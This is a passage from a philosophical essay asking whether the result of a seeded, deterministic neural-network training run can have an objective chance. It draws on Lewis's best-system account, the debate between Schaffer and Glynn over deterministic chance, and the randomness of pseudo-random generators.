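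Now take the results of the 1,000 runs of R, in order, as the facts to summarise. If the runs are independent and A has probability p in each, the whole record has probability p³⁰⁰(1 − p)⁷⁰⁰. Numbers this small are easier to compare as logarithms to base 2, in units called bits:

log₂ P = 300 log₂ p + 700 log₂(1 − p).

With p = 0.5, every run contributes −1 bit, so the total is −1,000 bits. With p = 0.3, the total is about −881 bits. The 119-bit difference means that the law "A with probability 0.3" makes the actual record more than 10³⁵ times as probable as the equally simple law "A with probability 0.5" does.

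Bits also measure the length of the record when it is encoded. The most economical code for p = 0.5 needs 1,000 bits, and the best code for p = 0.3 needs about 881. Schwarz points out that Lewis's picture closely resembles minimum description length, a method of choosing statistical models that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. In the simplest version, the statistician adds the length of the model to the length of the data when encoded with the model's help, and prefers the model with the smallest total. Lewis gave no such formula, but it shows how a chance can differ from a frequency. If 304 of the runs had learned A, a probability of 0.304 would have fitted better than 0.3 by only about 0.05 bits, while each extra decimal digit adds more than 3 bits to the model, so the best system would keep 0.3.

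None of these calculations depends on whether the events are deterministic. According to Loewer, Lewis thought that determinism excluded chance partly because he assumed that chances always come from dynamical laws, which fix the chance of a later event given the history up to some earlier time. Loewer sees no reason for this restriction and allows a system to include a probability distribution over initial conditions as well. If adding one to deterministic laws greatly improves fit and hardly reduces simplicity, the combination may well be the best system. He proposes Albert's three postulates as the best system of a Newtonian world because they are simple and imply close approximations to the principles of thermodynamics. The distribution is objective because it belongs to the best summary of what happens. It is consistent with the laws of motion because it concerns only how the world started.

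Training recipes already contain an initial distribution of this kind, such as OPEN-1B's bell curve for the initial weights. In physics, the initial distribution is a hypothesis about the whole universe. Loewer concedes that calling it a law makes some people uneasy, because a pattern in the initial conditions seems to need an explanation. The pattern in a network's initial weights has an ordinary explanation, since an engineer wrote the distribution into the program. Whether numbers from a pseudo-random generator can really follow that distribution is a separate question.

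### Belief and bad luck

A chance must also guide belief. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, argues that best-system chances do this because a system's probabilities are informative only to someone who lets them set her degrees of belief, and the system is judged partly on fit, which measures how well she would then do. A researcher who had credence 0.3 in A before each run of R would have given the actual record a far higher probability than a colleague whose credence was 0.5. The Principal Principle is built into the account because a number becomes a chance partly by being a good credence to have.

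This account faces a technical difficulty that Lewis called the "big bad bug". Loewer describes a world of 1,000 coin flips in which about half land heads, so the best system gives heads a chance of 1/2 on each flip. Suppose that exactly half of the first 500 land heads. The chance that the remaining 500 all land heads is then (1/2)⁵⁰⁰. But if they did, three quarters of all the flips would be heads, and a different system would be best. Someone who knows that the chance is 1/2, and that these flips are the whole history of the world, can therefore rule that future out, although the Principal Principle tells her to have a small positive credence in it. Lewis repaired the principle by matching credence to the chance of an outcome conditional on the theory of chance itself. That conditional chance is 0 here. For a single run of R, the repaired and original rules give almost the same credence,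 so the bug is no reason to deny that seed 42 had a chance of 0.3.

An objection that is harder to answer is that improbable things sometimes happen. Schwarz considers a world that contains only 1,000 tosses, 517 of them heads. Intuitively, the chance of heads could have been 0.5, 0.6, or even 0.9. On the best-system account it could not have been 0.9, because the chances depend entirely on the actual outcomes. Schwarz concedes that this conflicts with part of the ordinary notion of chance, but he thinks the account captures the parts that matter in science.

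For seeds, the intuition has a definite basis, because there are facts about what untried seeds would do. Suppose that 90% of all possible seeds led to A but, by extraordinary luck, only 300 of the researchers' 1,000 did. Most people would say that the chance had been 0.9 and the sample was unrepresentative. But a probability of 0.9 gives the actual results a log-probability of −2,371 bits, so a summary of the actual runs would still use 0.3. A defender of the best-system account has to accept 0.3 as the chance or include the behaviour of untried seeds among the facts to summarise.

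### The exact initial state as a rival

Schaffer, in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that in a deterministic world only a function whose values are all 0 or 1 can play the role of chance. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, quotes the part of this argument about best systems. Adding a probability distribution to the laws of motion may make them more informative, but a system that contains the laws of motion and the exact initial state of the world entails every detail of history. If that system is the best, there is no need for probabilities between 0 and 1.

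Lewis never explained how to measure complexity, so it is unclear whether the exact state of a universe, with the position of every particle to infinitely many decimal places, is too complicated for any good system to include. Carl Hoefer, whom Glynn quotes, asks whether the exact state adds infinite complexity, just one proposition, or something in between, and he finds no answer in Lewis or in intuition.

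For training runs, the lengths of the two systems can be compared directly. The script takes the place of the laws of motion, and the list of seeds takes the place of the exact initial state. If the researchers used seeds 1 to 1,000, the list is a single short phrase. The script may be thousands of characters long, but both systems need it, because a statistical law about runs of R has to specify R. Both also need a test for whether a network has learned A. Given the script and the test, the seeds determine the whole record, while the probability 0.3 leaves 881 bits of it, or about 110 characters, unspecified. (If the researchers drew their seeds blindly from the 32-bit integers, the list could take 32,000 bits, but then any record of which seed produced which result must contain the list too.) Judged by length alone, Schaffer's system is better, and his objection is stronger for training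 than for physics.

Schwarz imagines a world with deterministic laws and only a few thousand particles, so that its exact state could be described fairly briefly. Adding the simplest description of all the particles at some moment to the laws would make them maximally informative. Yet he thinks we would not regard the result as a very good physical theory, or conclude that everything in that world was physically necessary. Scientists want laws that apply to many separate systems from many starting points, because they often know a system's present state and want to work out its future.

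Glynn makes a similar point in Lewis's own terms by denying that Schaffer's system is as strong as possible. Lewis counted a system as strong if it specifies what will happen, or what the chances are, when situations of a certain kind arise. Consider crosses between two pea plants that each carry one dominant and one recessive version of a gene. Countless arrangements of particles would make up such a cross. The laws of motion and the exact initial state determine how every actual cross turns out. They do not entail that a cross of this kind has a 0.5 chance of producing offspring with two copies of the same version, because they include no probability distribution over the arrangements. Mendel's laws do give this chance. Glynn thinks that one could add the missing distribution to the physics without making it much more complex, by including a function that takes a large-scale description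 and returns a distribution, perhaps a uniform one, over the microscopic states compatible with it.

For R, the kind of situation is "a run of R", and each seed is one way for such a run to occur. Schaffer's system does better here than with peas, because the script determines the outcome for every seed, tried or untried, and so also the share of seeds that lead to A. Getting a probability for the next run from that share also requires a weighting of the seeds, which the script does not contain. People do not choose seeds evenly either, and some seeds, such as 42, are popular choices.

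So Glynn's reply is correct for R, but Schaffer's system needs only one more axiom, giving every seed equal weight, for a chance close to 0.3 to follow as a theorem. The resulting system would have the same structure as Loewer's system for physics, with the script in place of Newton's laws and a uniform distribution over seeds in place of one over initial states of the universe. Someone who uses the summary only to reproduce the 1,000 results doesn't need the extra axiom, but someone who wants to know what to expect from a run of R does.

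### Whether a recipe is general enough

Pea crosses are common, and biologists have good reason to want a law about them. R is one script with one dataset and one software version, and perhaps nobody will ever run it again, so it is not obvious that a summary of the whole world should include it.

*The Best Humean System for Statistical Mechanics* (Frigg and Hoefer, 2015) offers a version of Lewis's account that suits this question because it ties every chance to a kind of set-up. In the set-up for a coin toss, someone spins a nearly perfect, evenly weighted disc upwards at moderate speed and it lands on something soft. For a training run, the natural set-up is the recipe. This version also lets the best system include rules in the vocabulary of any science, whereas Lewis allowed only the vocabulary of fundamental physics.

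Their account also handles the list of seeds better. Frigg and Hoefer hold that a best system is a guide for creatures with limited knowledge, since an omniscient being would not need one. They therefore count a system as simpler if its users can easily derive predictions from it, which they call derivation-simplicity. Adding the rule "heads has probability 1/2" to the laws of physics makes the list of laws longer, but it spares people a calculation none of them could do. Likewise, someone who has only the script and the seeds must train 1,000 networks to find out how many learn A, while the rule "learning A has probability 0.3" gives her a good estimate at once.

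Frigg and Hoefer suggest that Kolmogorov complexity might make derivation-simplicity precise, but it gives the wrong result for training. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it, however long the program takes to run. A training script is short but takes a long time to run, so the record it produces counts as simple. A suitable measure would have to include computing time.

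Frigg and Hoefer judge a rule's strength by both the events and the kinds of set-up it covers. They imagine a world that contains only 10 coin tosses, 20 throws of a die and 50 spins of a roulette wheel. One rule for all gambling devices is better than three separate rules, and three separate rules are better than a system that leaves out roulette. A set-up counts even if it occurs only on Earth. If strength depended on how much of space and time a rule covered, the best summary of a universe with an endless cold future would be that almost nothing happens. But Frigg and Hoefer exclude rules for gerrymandered classes of objects and rules with only one or a few instances, because their argument that chances should guide belief fails for a system full of such rules.

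By these standards R is a borderline case. A thousand runs are more than a few, but the rule covers only one kind of set-up, and a rule for a whole family of recipes would be stronger. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the share of successful runs grew gradually above a certain network size, so one curve could cover many sizes, much as one rule covers coins and dice. The curve would not have to match each recipe's frequency exactly. If it gave 0.28 for R, it would fit R's 1,000 runs about 1.4 bits worse than 0.3 does, while stating a separate two-digit number for R would take nearly 7 bits. The best system would then contain the curve and no special rule for R, and the chance that a run of R learns A would be 0.28, even though 30% of the runs did.

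Recipes that people run only once raise a problem that Frigg and Hoefer find in Loewer's treatment of physics. His distribution applies only to the initial state of the universe. They argue that a distribution with a sharp peak at the actual initial state would be just as simple as a uniform one and would fit history much better. The peaked distribution would therefore be part of the best summary, and the usual probabilities of statistical mechanics would not be chances. Frigg and Hoefer avoid this by applying the theory to the many small systems that physicists study, such as gases in containers. Each system has its own initial state, and the distribution summarises all of them. If these states are spread fairly evenly, a peaked distribution fits them badly.

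A peaked distribution over states of the universe may be less simple than a uniform one, since someone has to specify where the peak is, but a seed like 42 is easy to specify. Its two digits take about 7 bits, while equal weights for all 32-bit seeds give 42 a log-probability of −32 bits. If the history of a recipe consists of one run with seed 42, as it does for OPEN-1B, the better summary puts all the weight on 42, and every outcome of that run has a chance of 0 or 1. An outcome of such a run can have an intermediate chance only if the run is treated as a member of some wider kind that people have trained many times, such as language models of about that size. The run belongs to many such kinds, and A may be more common in some than in others, so the chance of A depends on which of them the best system has a rule for.

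## Chance relative to a level of description

If the best summary of the world contains a rule for runs of R, the run with seed 42 may have had a 0.3 chance of learning A. But the script and the seed together entail that it would learn A, which seems to make the chance 1. Lewis thought that such different chances for one event could not be reconciled, writing that "it can't be done".

Schaffer supplied the arguments that Lewis left out. He counts a function as chance only if it has the right connections to credence, possibility, time, intrinsicness, lawhood and causation. He claims that in a deterministic world, a chance between 0 and 1 would break the connections to laws, credence and possibility. Glynn sets out Schaffer's case premise by premise and answers all three arguments with the idea that chance is relative to a level of description as well as to a time. He gets this idea from laws,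 so the argument from laws comes first.

### Two laws for one pea plant

Philosophers generally expect chances to follow from laws. Under Schaffer's version, the Lawful Magnitude Principle, if the chance of an outcome at time t is x, then the history of the world up to t and the laws of nature together entail that the chance is x. His second premise is that in a deterministic world, this history and these laws entail a chance of 1 for everything that will happen and 0 for everything else. A chance of 0.3 in such a world would have to follow from the same facts that entail a chance of 0 or 1, which is a contradiction.

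When the run with seed 42 starts, the history already includes its seed and recipe, so the principle gives A a chance of 1. There seems to be no law that could give A a chance of 0.3.

Glynn replies that the second premise considers only the fundamental laws. Special sciences, such as genetics and meteorology, have laws of their own. Many of these are probabilistic, and they could hold even if the underlying physics were deterministic. His main example is a cross between two pea plants, Jim and Jill. Each carries one dominant and one recessive version of the gene for pea shape, and the same for colour. Round and yellow are dominant, and wrinkled and green are recessive. Their offspring, Tom, has round peas unless he inherits two recessive versions for shape, so the probability of round peas is 3/4. He has green peas only if he inherits two recessive versions for colour, which has a probability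 of 1/4. Mendel's laws treat the two traits as independent, so Tom's chance of having round, green peas is

3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the world is Newtonian. Given the laws of motion and the exact arrangement of particles at the time of the cross, the chance is either 1 or 0.

Glynn accepts both results. An outcome can have one chance at noon and another at one o'clock without contradiction, because chance depends on the time as well as on the outcome and the world. He adds the level as a further input. The chance of O at time t and level l, written ch_{t,l}(O), is the chance that follows from the history up to t and the laws of level l. Tom's chance of round, green peas is then 0.1875 at the level of genetics and 0 or 1 at the level of microphysics. The Lawful Magnitude Principle still holds if it requires each chance to follow from the laws of its own level.

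Schaffer foresaw this kind of move. In a footnote, he assumes that chance depends only on the outcome, the world and the time, and treats "chance" with further inputs as a separate question. Glynn replies that he wants to know whether deterministic chances exist, not whether they exist under that assumption.

His reply depends on Mendel's laws being genuine laws, and he argues that they do everything laws are supposed to do. Experiments confirm them. Mendel crossed 29,000 pea plants, and his two-trait crosses gave ratios of 9:3:3:1, in which round, green peas are one of the 3s. The laws also support claims about crosses that nobody made. If someone had crossed two plants like Jim and Jill yesterday, the offspring would have had a 0.1875 chance of round, green peas, and this can be true even if there is no fact about exactly where every particle would have been. Similarly, researchers who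 have run R a thousand times can say that a run they decided against would have had about a 0.3 chance of learning A, even if there is no fact about which seed they would have used.

### Which evidence counts

The argument from credence starts from the Principal Principle, C(O | ch(O) = x & E) = x, and has three steps.

1. The history up to t (H) and the laws (L) are admissible, so they can serve as the evidence E.
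2. H and L entail what the chance is, so the clause that states the chance is redundant. Without it, the principle becomes C(O | H & L) = ch(O).
3. In a deterministic world, H and L entail either O or its negation. The left-hand side is therefore 1 or 0, and so is the chance.

Lewis takes the first two steps, and philosophers call the result the reformulated Principal Principle. Schaffer adds the third, which rules out a chance of 0.3 for the run with seed 42.

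Glynn rejects the first step. The exact state of the particles and the laws of motion bear on Tom's peas by entailing what they will look like, whatever the Mendelian chance may be. Relative to that chance, they are inadmissible. Hoefer had already made the same objection, and Glynn compares the case to learning what the chance will be at some later time, which also gives someone more information than the present chance does. His corrected formula includes only the laws of the level in question:

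C(O | H & L_l) = ch_{t,l}(O).

In a footnote, Glynn admits that this may still include too much, because the complete history can reveal the laws of other levels. He suggests including only the historical facts that belong to level l. The restriction matters for training for a simpler reason. The complete history may include the log of an earlier run with seed 42, and a researcher who has read the log can be sure, without knowing any microphysics, that the next run with that seed will learn A. The formula can give a credence of 0.3 only if the history it uses omits either the seed or the log.

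Glynn's formula does not settle what someone should believe if she knows the laws of every level and the whole history, but he finds it plausible that she should follow the microphysical chance. On this view, the lower-level chance takes priority when the two differ and a person knows both. The higher-level chance then seems to be a guide for people with limited information. Schaffer classes such probabilities as epistemic, meaning that they concern what people should believe given what they know.

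Glynn replies that a chance function whose only values are 0 and 1 would serve those people badly. A geneticist who knows Mendel's laws and the genes of both parents should have credence 0.1875 that an offspring pea will be round and green. That is correct, but it shows only that she needs an intermediate probability, and a well-informed credence would serve her as well as a chance. The argument from credence therefore seems to favor neither side.

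### What else could have happened

The third argument uses the Realization Principle. If an outcome has a chance above 0 at time t, it must happen in some possible world with the same laws and the same history up to t. Suppose the run with seed 42 had a 0.3 chance of learning A and hence a 0.7 chance of learning B. Then the run would have to learn B in some world with the same laws, script, seed and machine. Determinism excludes any such world, so the chance of B was 0.

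Glynn's version of the principle requires the two worlds to match only in the laws at the relevant level. Mendel's laws and the facts about the cross do not rule out round, green peas, even if the laws of motion do. He argues that this version is closer to what people mean by chance. A meteorologist who gives a hurricane a 35% chance of reaching southern Florida needs no opinion on whether fundamental physics already rules that out.

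Glynn also describes a world whose physics is very slightly indeterministic. Tom is almost certain to have round, green peas, but an extremely improbable quantum event could prevent it. The original principle then permits a Mendelian chance of 0.8125 that Tom's peas will be of some other type. If the quantum event were impossible, the principle would reduce that chance to 0. Glynn finds it implausible that such a large chance could depend on such a remote possibility.

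Stray particles can flip a bit in a computer's memory. On ordinary hardware, there may therefore be a world with the same laws and history in which seed 42 leads to B, and the Realization Principle then permits a 0.7 chance of B. The principle would rule out that chance on hardware that corrected every error, yet no researcher would revise the 0.7 after switching to such hardware. Schaffer could reply that his principle is only a necessary condition, and that the true chance of B is close to 0 on both machines. But then the principle adds little to the case against 0.7, which depends on his other arguments.

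Emery, in *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation*, thinks that compatibilism, the view that chances between 0 and 1 can exist in a deterministic world, should be the default. Judging whether something is possible requires holding some facts fixed. The Realization Principle holds fixed the laws and every microscopic detail of the past. A rival principle holds fixed the laws and only the large-scale past, which leaves open whether an ice cube in warm water will melt. Emery looks for a reason to prefer the first principle that doesn't also justify holding the future fixed. If the future were fixed too, even an indeterministic quantum experiment would have no chances between 0 and 1.

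Emery considers several reasons for treating the microscopic past differently from the future. One is that the past exists and the future does not, but she argues that this fits badly with relativity, which has no single division of events into past, present and future. Another is that the microscopic past contains all the causes. Emery doubts this, because a cue ball would still have knocked the eight ball into the pocket if one of its particles had moved slightly differently. A third is that people could in principle discover the microscopic past but not the future. But in practice, nobody can measure every particle in a glass of water, and if we imagine a demon that could, we may as well imagine one that could observe the future. Emery finds no good reason, so she accepts both micro-chances and macro-chances.

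Her answers to the second and third candidates work less well for seeds. The seed is an ordinary cause of the result, since changing it to another number would quite probably have led to B. The seed is also written in a configuration file, so anyone with that file, the script and the right machine can find out what seed 42 leads to before the official run has finished. Emery mentions a proposal by Handfield and Wilson on which an outcome has a chance between 0 and 1 only if the evidence that people could acquire leaves it open. On this proposal, an ice cube's melting can have such a chance, but the result of the run with seed 42 cannot.

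If chance depends on obtainable evidence, it matters that people can read the seed. Suppose the program took its seed from the machine's clock and nobody could recover the number afterwards. The training would proceed in exactly the same way, but the outcome might have a chance of 0.3. Anyone who thinks chance depends only on the physical process will see this as a reason to deny that it depends on obtainable evidence.

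### Whether a recipe is a level

Glynn's replies can be used to defend the 0.3 chance only if recipe R belongs to a higher level of description than R with seed 42. He does not claim that chances strictly between 0 and 1 can exist at a level whose own laws are deterministic, and the laws at the level of the training program are deterministic.

Glynn separates levels by realisation. Two sciences describe different levels if various arrangements of the properties that one studies realise the properties that the other studies, as arrangements of particles realise pea crosses. Otherwise, they describe parts of the same level. His example of this second case is climatology and the study of human industry. Industry helps to explain climate change, but a climate does not consist of factories.

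Leaving the seed out of R makes the description less specific, but does not raise it to a higher level. Seeds appear to pass the test because every run of R has some seed, so "R with seed 1" and "R with seed 2" look like different ways of realising a run of R. But leaving out any setting produces a similar list. If researchers omit the step size instead, "step size 0.001" and "step size 0.002" become different ways of completing the recipe. The seed and the step size are lines in the same configuration file, and deleting either leaves a description in the same terms.

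A better candidate for a higher level describes networks by the algorithms they use. Networks with very different weights can use the same algorithm, so many arrangements of weights realise the use of A, much as many arrangements of particles realise a genetic trait. The start of training also has a large-scale description. Many arrays of numbers realise "initial weights in a bell curve of this width", and many orders of the examples realise "well-shuffled data". A rule that 30% of the networks that start this way learn A connects one large-scale property with another. The rule does not refer to seeds, and 42 only labels one of the detailed starting states it covers. If that rule is a law, the run with seed 42 had a chance of learning A of 0.3 at this level and 1 at the level of the program.

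Even so, 0.3 may be the wrong figure for seed 42. Suppose this seed gives one part of the network unusually large initial weights, and 80% of networks with this feature learn A. If the size of those weights counts as a large-scale fact, the higher-level chance of A for this run was 0.8. Giving the chance as 0.3 assumes either that no such feature exists or that it belongs to the lower level. Glynn's criterion separates genes from particles well enough, but it doesn't determine how coarse a description of the weights has to be to count as higher-level.

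Training runs also differ from pea crosses in that researchers can repeat them exactly. In *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, Bradley (2017) lists features that philosophers attribute to chance, one of which is that exact duplicates have the same chances. He adds that the whole set-up must be duplicated, since a coin's twin on the Moon would fall differently. Researchers can repeat the run with seed 42 with a single command, but nobody can duplicate a pea cross down to the last particle.

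Suppose that a run has learned A and researchers repeat it 1,000 times with the same seed. If each repetition had an independent 0.3 chance of learning A, the chance that they all would is 0.3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵²³. In fact they will all learn A, provided that the hardware works. Anyone who defends the 0.3 chance should therefore deny that the repetitions are independent. Before the first run, the chance that all the runs would learn A was 0.3, and the chance that none would was 0.7. Once the first run has learned A, that result is part of the history, and each later repetition has a chance of 1 of learning A.

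This is consistent, but the higher-level history must then record that the runs share a seed. A level that leaves out seeds omits the most reliable regularity in the subject, that the same recipe and seed give the same network. If the level includes the seeds' values, it is deterministic, which rules out a chance of 0.3. A level could instead record whether two runs share a seed but not which seed it is, though there seems to be little reason to choose that level except to keep the chance of 0.3.

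### Chances relative to anything

If a recipe is not a level, every chance could instead be relative to a set-up, which is Alan Hájek's view and one Glynn endorses. The set-up "a run of R" gives A a chance of 0.3, while the set-up "a run of R with seed 42" gives A a chance of 1. This view needs no theory of levels, but it allows a very large number of chances.

Emery asks which of these relative probabilities would count as chances. She imagines a physicist, Sally, whose magnets deflect most silver atoms upwards. Someone secretly turns the magnets upside down. Relative to what Sally knows, the next atom will very probably go up. Emery calls this probability "Sally-chance". If it is a chance too, it is no longer clear how chances differ from credences.

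Emery's solution is that chances explain frequencies. Suppose that, by a fluke, most atoms continue to go up after the tampering. Sally's knowledge has no effect on silver atoms, so Sally-chance does not explain this frequency, and Emery's criterion gives no reason to count it as a chance. In the ice cube case, the high probability of melting does explain why most ice cubes melt, so it is a chance even though the laws are deterministic. A rival explanation is that each ice cube started in a microscopic state that leads to melting. Emery replies that a probability only has to explain the frequency, and need not be the best explanation. She states the criterion for very high probabilities and leaves open whether a chance also explains a single outcome.

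Extending the criterion to 0.3 raises the question of what the probability adds beyond the proportion of seeds that lead to A. Bradley describes a result that suggests an answer. It comes from the method of arbitrary functions, which goes back to Henri Poincaré. If the starting states that lead to different outcomes are thoroughly mixed, almost any smooth distribution over starting states gives roughly the same probabilities for the outcomes.

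The seeds that lead to A are presumably scattered among the integers with no simple pattern. If so, about 30% of runs will learn A whether researchers prefer low numbers or high ones, as long as they use many different seeds. The step sizes that lead to A, by contrast, may all lie within one range, in which case the share of runs that learn A would depend on which step sizes people like to use. This difference gives some reason to treat 0.3 as a property of R, but no similar reason to assign one figure to "R with any step size". Bradley also points out, however, that each starting state has its own definite outcome. The scattering explains why the frequency is stable, but seed 42 leads to A regardless of how the other seeds are distributed.

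### Settled outcomes and shifting contexts

Eagle (2019), in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, thinks the dispute about possibility has reached a stalemate. Both sides agree that whatever has a chance of happening must be possible. Compatibilists take the probabilities in science to be chances and conclude that some sense of "possible" must fit them. Their opponents deny that those probabilities are chances, because they start from a strict sense of "possible".

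Eagle therefore offers an argument that does not use the word. If an outcome has some chance of happening, it cannot already be settled that it will not happen. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws settle the entire future, so no future outcome has a chance between 0 and 1. An outcome can be settled without everyone knowing it, as when someone who arrives late at a meeting may be surprised to learn that a vote has already taken place.

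As Eagle observes, an appeal to levels is less convincing here. A higher-level description can leave out the facts that settle an outcome, but the outcome is still settled. His point is especially strong for the run with seed 42, because once the program has started, only one network can result, whether or not anyone mentions the seed.

He thinks most compatibilists should respond by denying that determinism settles the future. On a Humean view, the laws depend partly on events that have not yet happened, so it may be unsettled what the laws are and therefore what will follow from them. This does not help much with seeds, because arithmetic determines what R yields from seed 42, and arithmetic does not depend on later events. The laws of physics affect only whether the machine does the arithmetic correctly, and any doubt about that is unrelated to the figure 0.3.

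Eagle (2011) is more sympathetic to deterministic chance than Schaffer, although he agrees with him that the existing defences fail. He connects chance with ability, holding that something has a chance of happening if and only if it can happen. It sounds contradictory to say that a coin can land heads but has no chance of doing so.

What something can do depends on which facts are being considered. In Lewis's example, a man can speak Finnish given the structure of his larynx, but not given that he never learned it. Similarly, the run with seed 42 can learn B given its recipe, but not given both its recipe and its seed. Both statements are objectively true, and context determines which one a speaker is making. On this account, "a run of R has a 30% chance of learning A" is true in most conversations, whereas "the run with seed 42 had a 30% chance of learning A" tends to be false because it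 draws attention to the seed.

Following Lewis, Eagle notes that it is easy to bring new facts into a conversation and hard to make people disregard them. He denies that a statement is truer because it was made with more facts in view. His account explains well why people hesitate over the sentence about seed 42. It gives less support to the figure of 0.3, because the link between chance and ability only distinguishes zero from nonzero chances.

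### Objective probabilities that are not chances

Aidan Lyon takes a position between these two sides. According to Bradley, Lyon regards higher-level probabilities in deterministic worlds as objective features of the world, not credences, but he calls them counterfactual probabilities instead of chances. His reason for denying that they are chances is close to Schaffer's argument from credence. Lyon thinks truths about history and the laws are clearly admissible, so a probability between 0 and 1 cannot guide belief in a deterministic world as a chance should.

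Bradley does not find the distinction compelling and asks whether the dispute is merely verbal. He says that anyone who thinks real chances exist only at the fundamental level must show that there is such a level. This is a reasonable demand in physics. For a training run, however, the code and configuration file can be inspected, and they are enough to show what is wrong with giving the run with seed 42 a chance of 0.3, without appeal to a fundamental level.

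Refusing to call these probabilities chances may conflict with Glynn's argument that causes generally raise the chances of their effects, which means that an effect has a higher chance given its cause than without it. On the usual definition of conditional probability, this comparison is defined only if the cause has a chance between 0 and 1. If every chance in a deterministic world were 0 or 1, no cause there could raise the chance of anything. Glynn concedes that this principle is contentious and that Hájek rejects the usual definition. Lyon might also say that causes raise counterfactual probabilities. When the researchers in the grammar experiment changed the mixture of training sentences, the share of runs that learned each rule changed, and one can report that result without using the word "chance".

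In *Compatibilism about Chance and Determinism*, Emery acknowledges that her argument about possibility shows only that deterministic chances could exist, not that they exist in the actual world or in worlds much like it. A simple argument for the stronger conclusion is that the probabilities in our best deterministic theories must be objective because we use them to make predictions. Emery is not convinced, because the rules scientists use for prediction may depend partly on what evidence people can obtain and how they reason. This doubt applies to Frigg and Hoefer's version of the best system. She is more hopeful about an argument from the explanatory role of chance, but warns that it may favour chances that Humeans cannot accept, since a chance that merely summarises events may be unable to explain them.

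For the run with seed 42, Lyon's view seems the most accurate. The 0.3 does not depend on anyone's opinion, and it supports claims about runs that nobody carried out, but anyone who reads the file and repeats the run has good reason to ignore it. Before a seed is picked, however, even Schaffer could accept a 0.3 chance that the next run will learn A, if a truly indeterministic quantum process is about to pick the seed, every seed is equally likely, and 30% of seeds lead to A. Once the process picks 42, that chance becomes 1.

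## Pseudo-random numbers as a source of chance

When a quantum process is about to pick the seed, the result of the run has a chance in the ordinary sense. But most seeds come from somewhere like a line in a configuration file, and a program computes all the numbers that follow. A seeded run differs from a throw of a die in a way that rules out one reading of the figure 0.3, although people tend to picture the generator as a machine that throws dice very quickly.

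### A fact of arithmetic

Suppose the computer follows its specification exactly, including the rules for rounding. The final weights are then F_R(42), and whether a network with those weights uses A follows from the definition of F_R and the test for A. "R with seed 42 yields A" is therefore a mathematical truth, like "the 42nd prime number is 181". Mathematical truths hold in every possible case, so by the axioms of probability, every probability function assigns them 1, whatever the laws of nature are. Glynn's levels do not change this, because a chance at any level is still a probability.

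Chance is easier to defend for a die than for F_R(42). A die that leaves the hand in a certain exact state will land on six, but only because of the laws of motion, which could have been different. Someone who defends the chance of 1/6 can therefore look for a probability function that leaves the result open. No such function exists for F_R(42), because its value could not have been different.

A chance can still attach to which seed a run uses. Write S_A for the set of seeds that lead to A. Then, for a run whose seed the description leaves open,

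ch(the run learns A) = Σ ch(the run uses seed s), summed over all s in S_A.

Every chance on the right-hand side concerns the choice of seed. If all seeds are equally likely and 30% of them are in S_A, the sum is 0.3. If a programmer has firmly decided on 42, and 42 is in S_A, the sum is practically 1. The phrase "this run" can be ambiguous, because a run can be identified by when it started or by its seed. "The run that started at noon on Tuesday learned A" is contingent, because someone might have typed 43 on Tuesday. "The run of R with seed 42 learned A" is contingent only because the machine might have broken down or never run the program.

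Uncertainty about a seed that nobody has tried resembles uncertainty about a digit of pi that nobody has computed. A person can reasonably have credence 0.1 that the 10³⁰th decimal digit is a 7, since each of the ten digits fills about a tenth of the known decimal places, but hardly anyone would say that the digit has a 0.1 chance of being a 7. Strictly, the rules of probability require credence 0 or 1 here too, but only someone with unlimited time to calculate could follow them. If a quantum device picked one of the first trillion digits, there would be a real chance of about 0.1 that the chosen digit was a 7, and that chance would come entirely from the device.

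A person can also encounter the same fact under two descriptions. Suppose a researcher finds an unlabelled network on a disk, tests it, and becomes certain that it uses A. She doesn't know that the file came from seed 42, so she still has credence 0.3 that seed 42 leads to A. The 0.3 measures what she has not worked out. De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, discusses cases of this type, in which someone unknowingly has two credences in the same state of affairs. De Canson doubts that the person is irrational, but thinks that in some sense the credences cannot both be correct.

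### Random sequences and chancy processes

The numbers that a generator produces look random, but this alone does not show that the generator involves chance. In *Probability and Randomness*, Eagle distinguishes a random process, which involves genuine chance, from a random product, which is a disorderly, patternless series of outcomes, however it came about. A fair coin can land heads 100 times in a row, and that series has the same chance, 1/2¹⁰⁰, as any particular jumble of 100 heads and tails. Both series come from a random process, but only the jumble is a random product.

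Mathematicians have defined "patternless" precisely in several ways. Richard von Mises proposed that no gambling system should work on a random sequence, meaning that no rule for choosing when to bet picks out a subsequence with different frequencies. Alonzo Church later restricted the rules to those that a computer could follow. Andrei Kolmogorov proposed that a random finite sequence has no description much shorter than itself.

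Pseudo-random sequences fail all of these tests. A few lines of code and the seed 42 describe all 1.6 billion initial weights of OPEN-1B, and a gambler who had both could win every bet. With 32-bit seeds, the generator can also produce only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, at most 2³² of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ that are a million bits long. Eagle concludes that pseudo-random sequences are random in neither sense, since chance does not produce them and they do have a pattern, even if it is too hard to exploit.

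A deterministic process can have a random product. One such process starts with a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole part. The successive whole parts are the binary digits of the starting number, and for almost every starting number they form a random sequence. The randomness comes entirely from the starting number, which takes infinitely many digits to specify. Some of the chaotic systems in classical physics that Eagle describes can produce random sequences in a similar way. A 32-bit seed, by contrast, has only 32 binary digits, so it can supply very little randomness.

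A chance process can also produce a sequence that is not random. In Eagle's example, two dice are thrown repeatedly, and each double six is recorded as 1 and any other result as 0. The resulting sequence is nearly all zeros and so easy to compress, even though the process is as chancy as any other dice throw. Likewise, if a quantum device had picked the seeds for the 1,000 runs of R, the results would still compress from 1,000 bits to about 881, because A is less common than B.

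The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* explains that whether an outcome happens by chance depends on the process that led to it. A coin placed heads up on a table does not show heads by chance, though it looks just like one that was tossed and landed that way. Suppose two laboratories run R with seed 42, one because a quantum device picked 42 and the other because the programmer always uses it. The two networks have identical weights, but only the first laboratory got A by chance, and the only chance event was the device's selection of the seed before training began.

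Eagle accepts that a random-looking sequence is usually good evidence of a chancy process. Pseudo-random numbers are an exception by design, because a deterministic algorithm produces them. A statistician who saw only the initial weights of OPEN-1B would probably infer independent draws from a bell curve. The weights do fit a bell curve, but the algorithm computed them from a seed. Eagle thinks the physical characteristics of a process are generally a better guide to whether it is chancy than the appearance of its output, and for a training run one can read the code.

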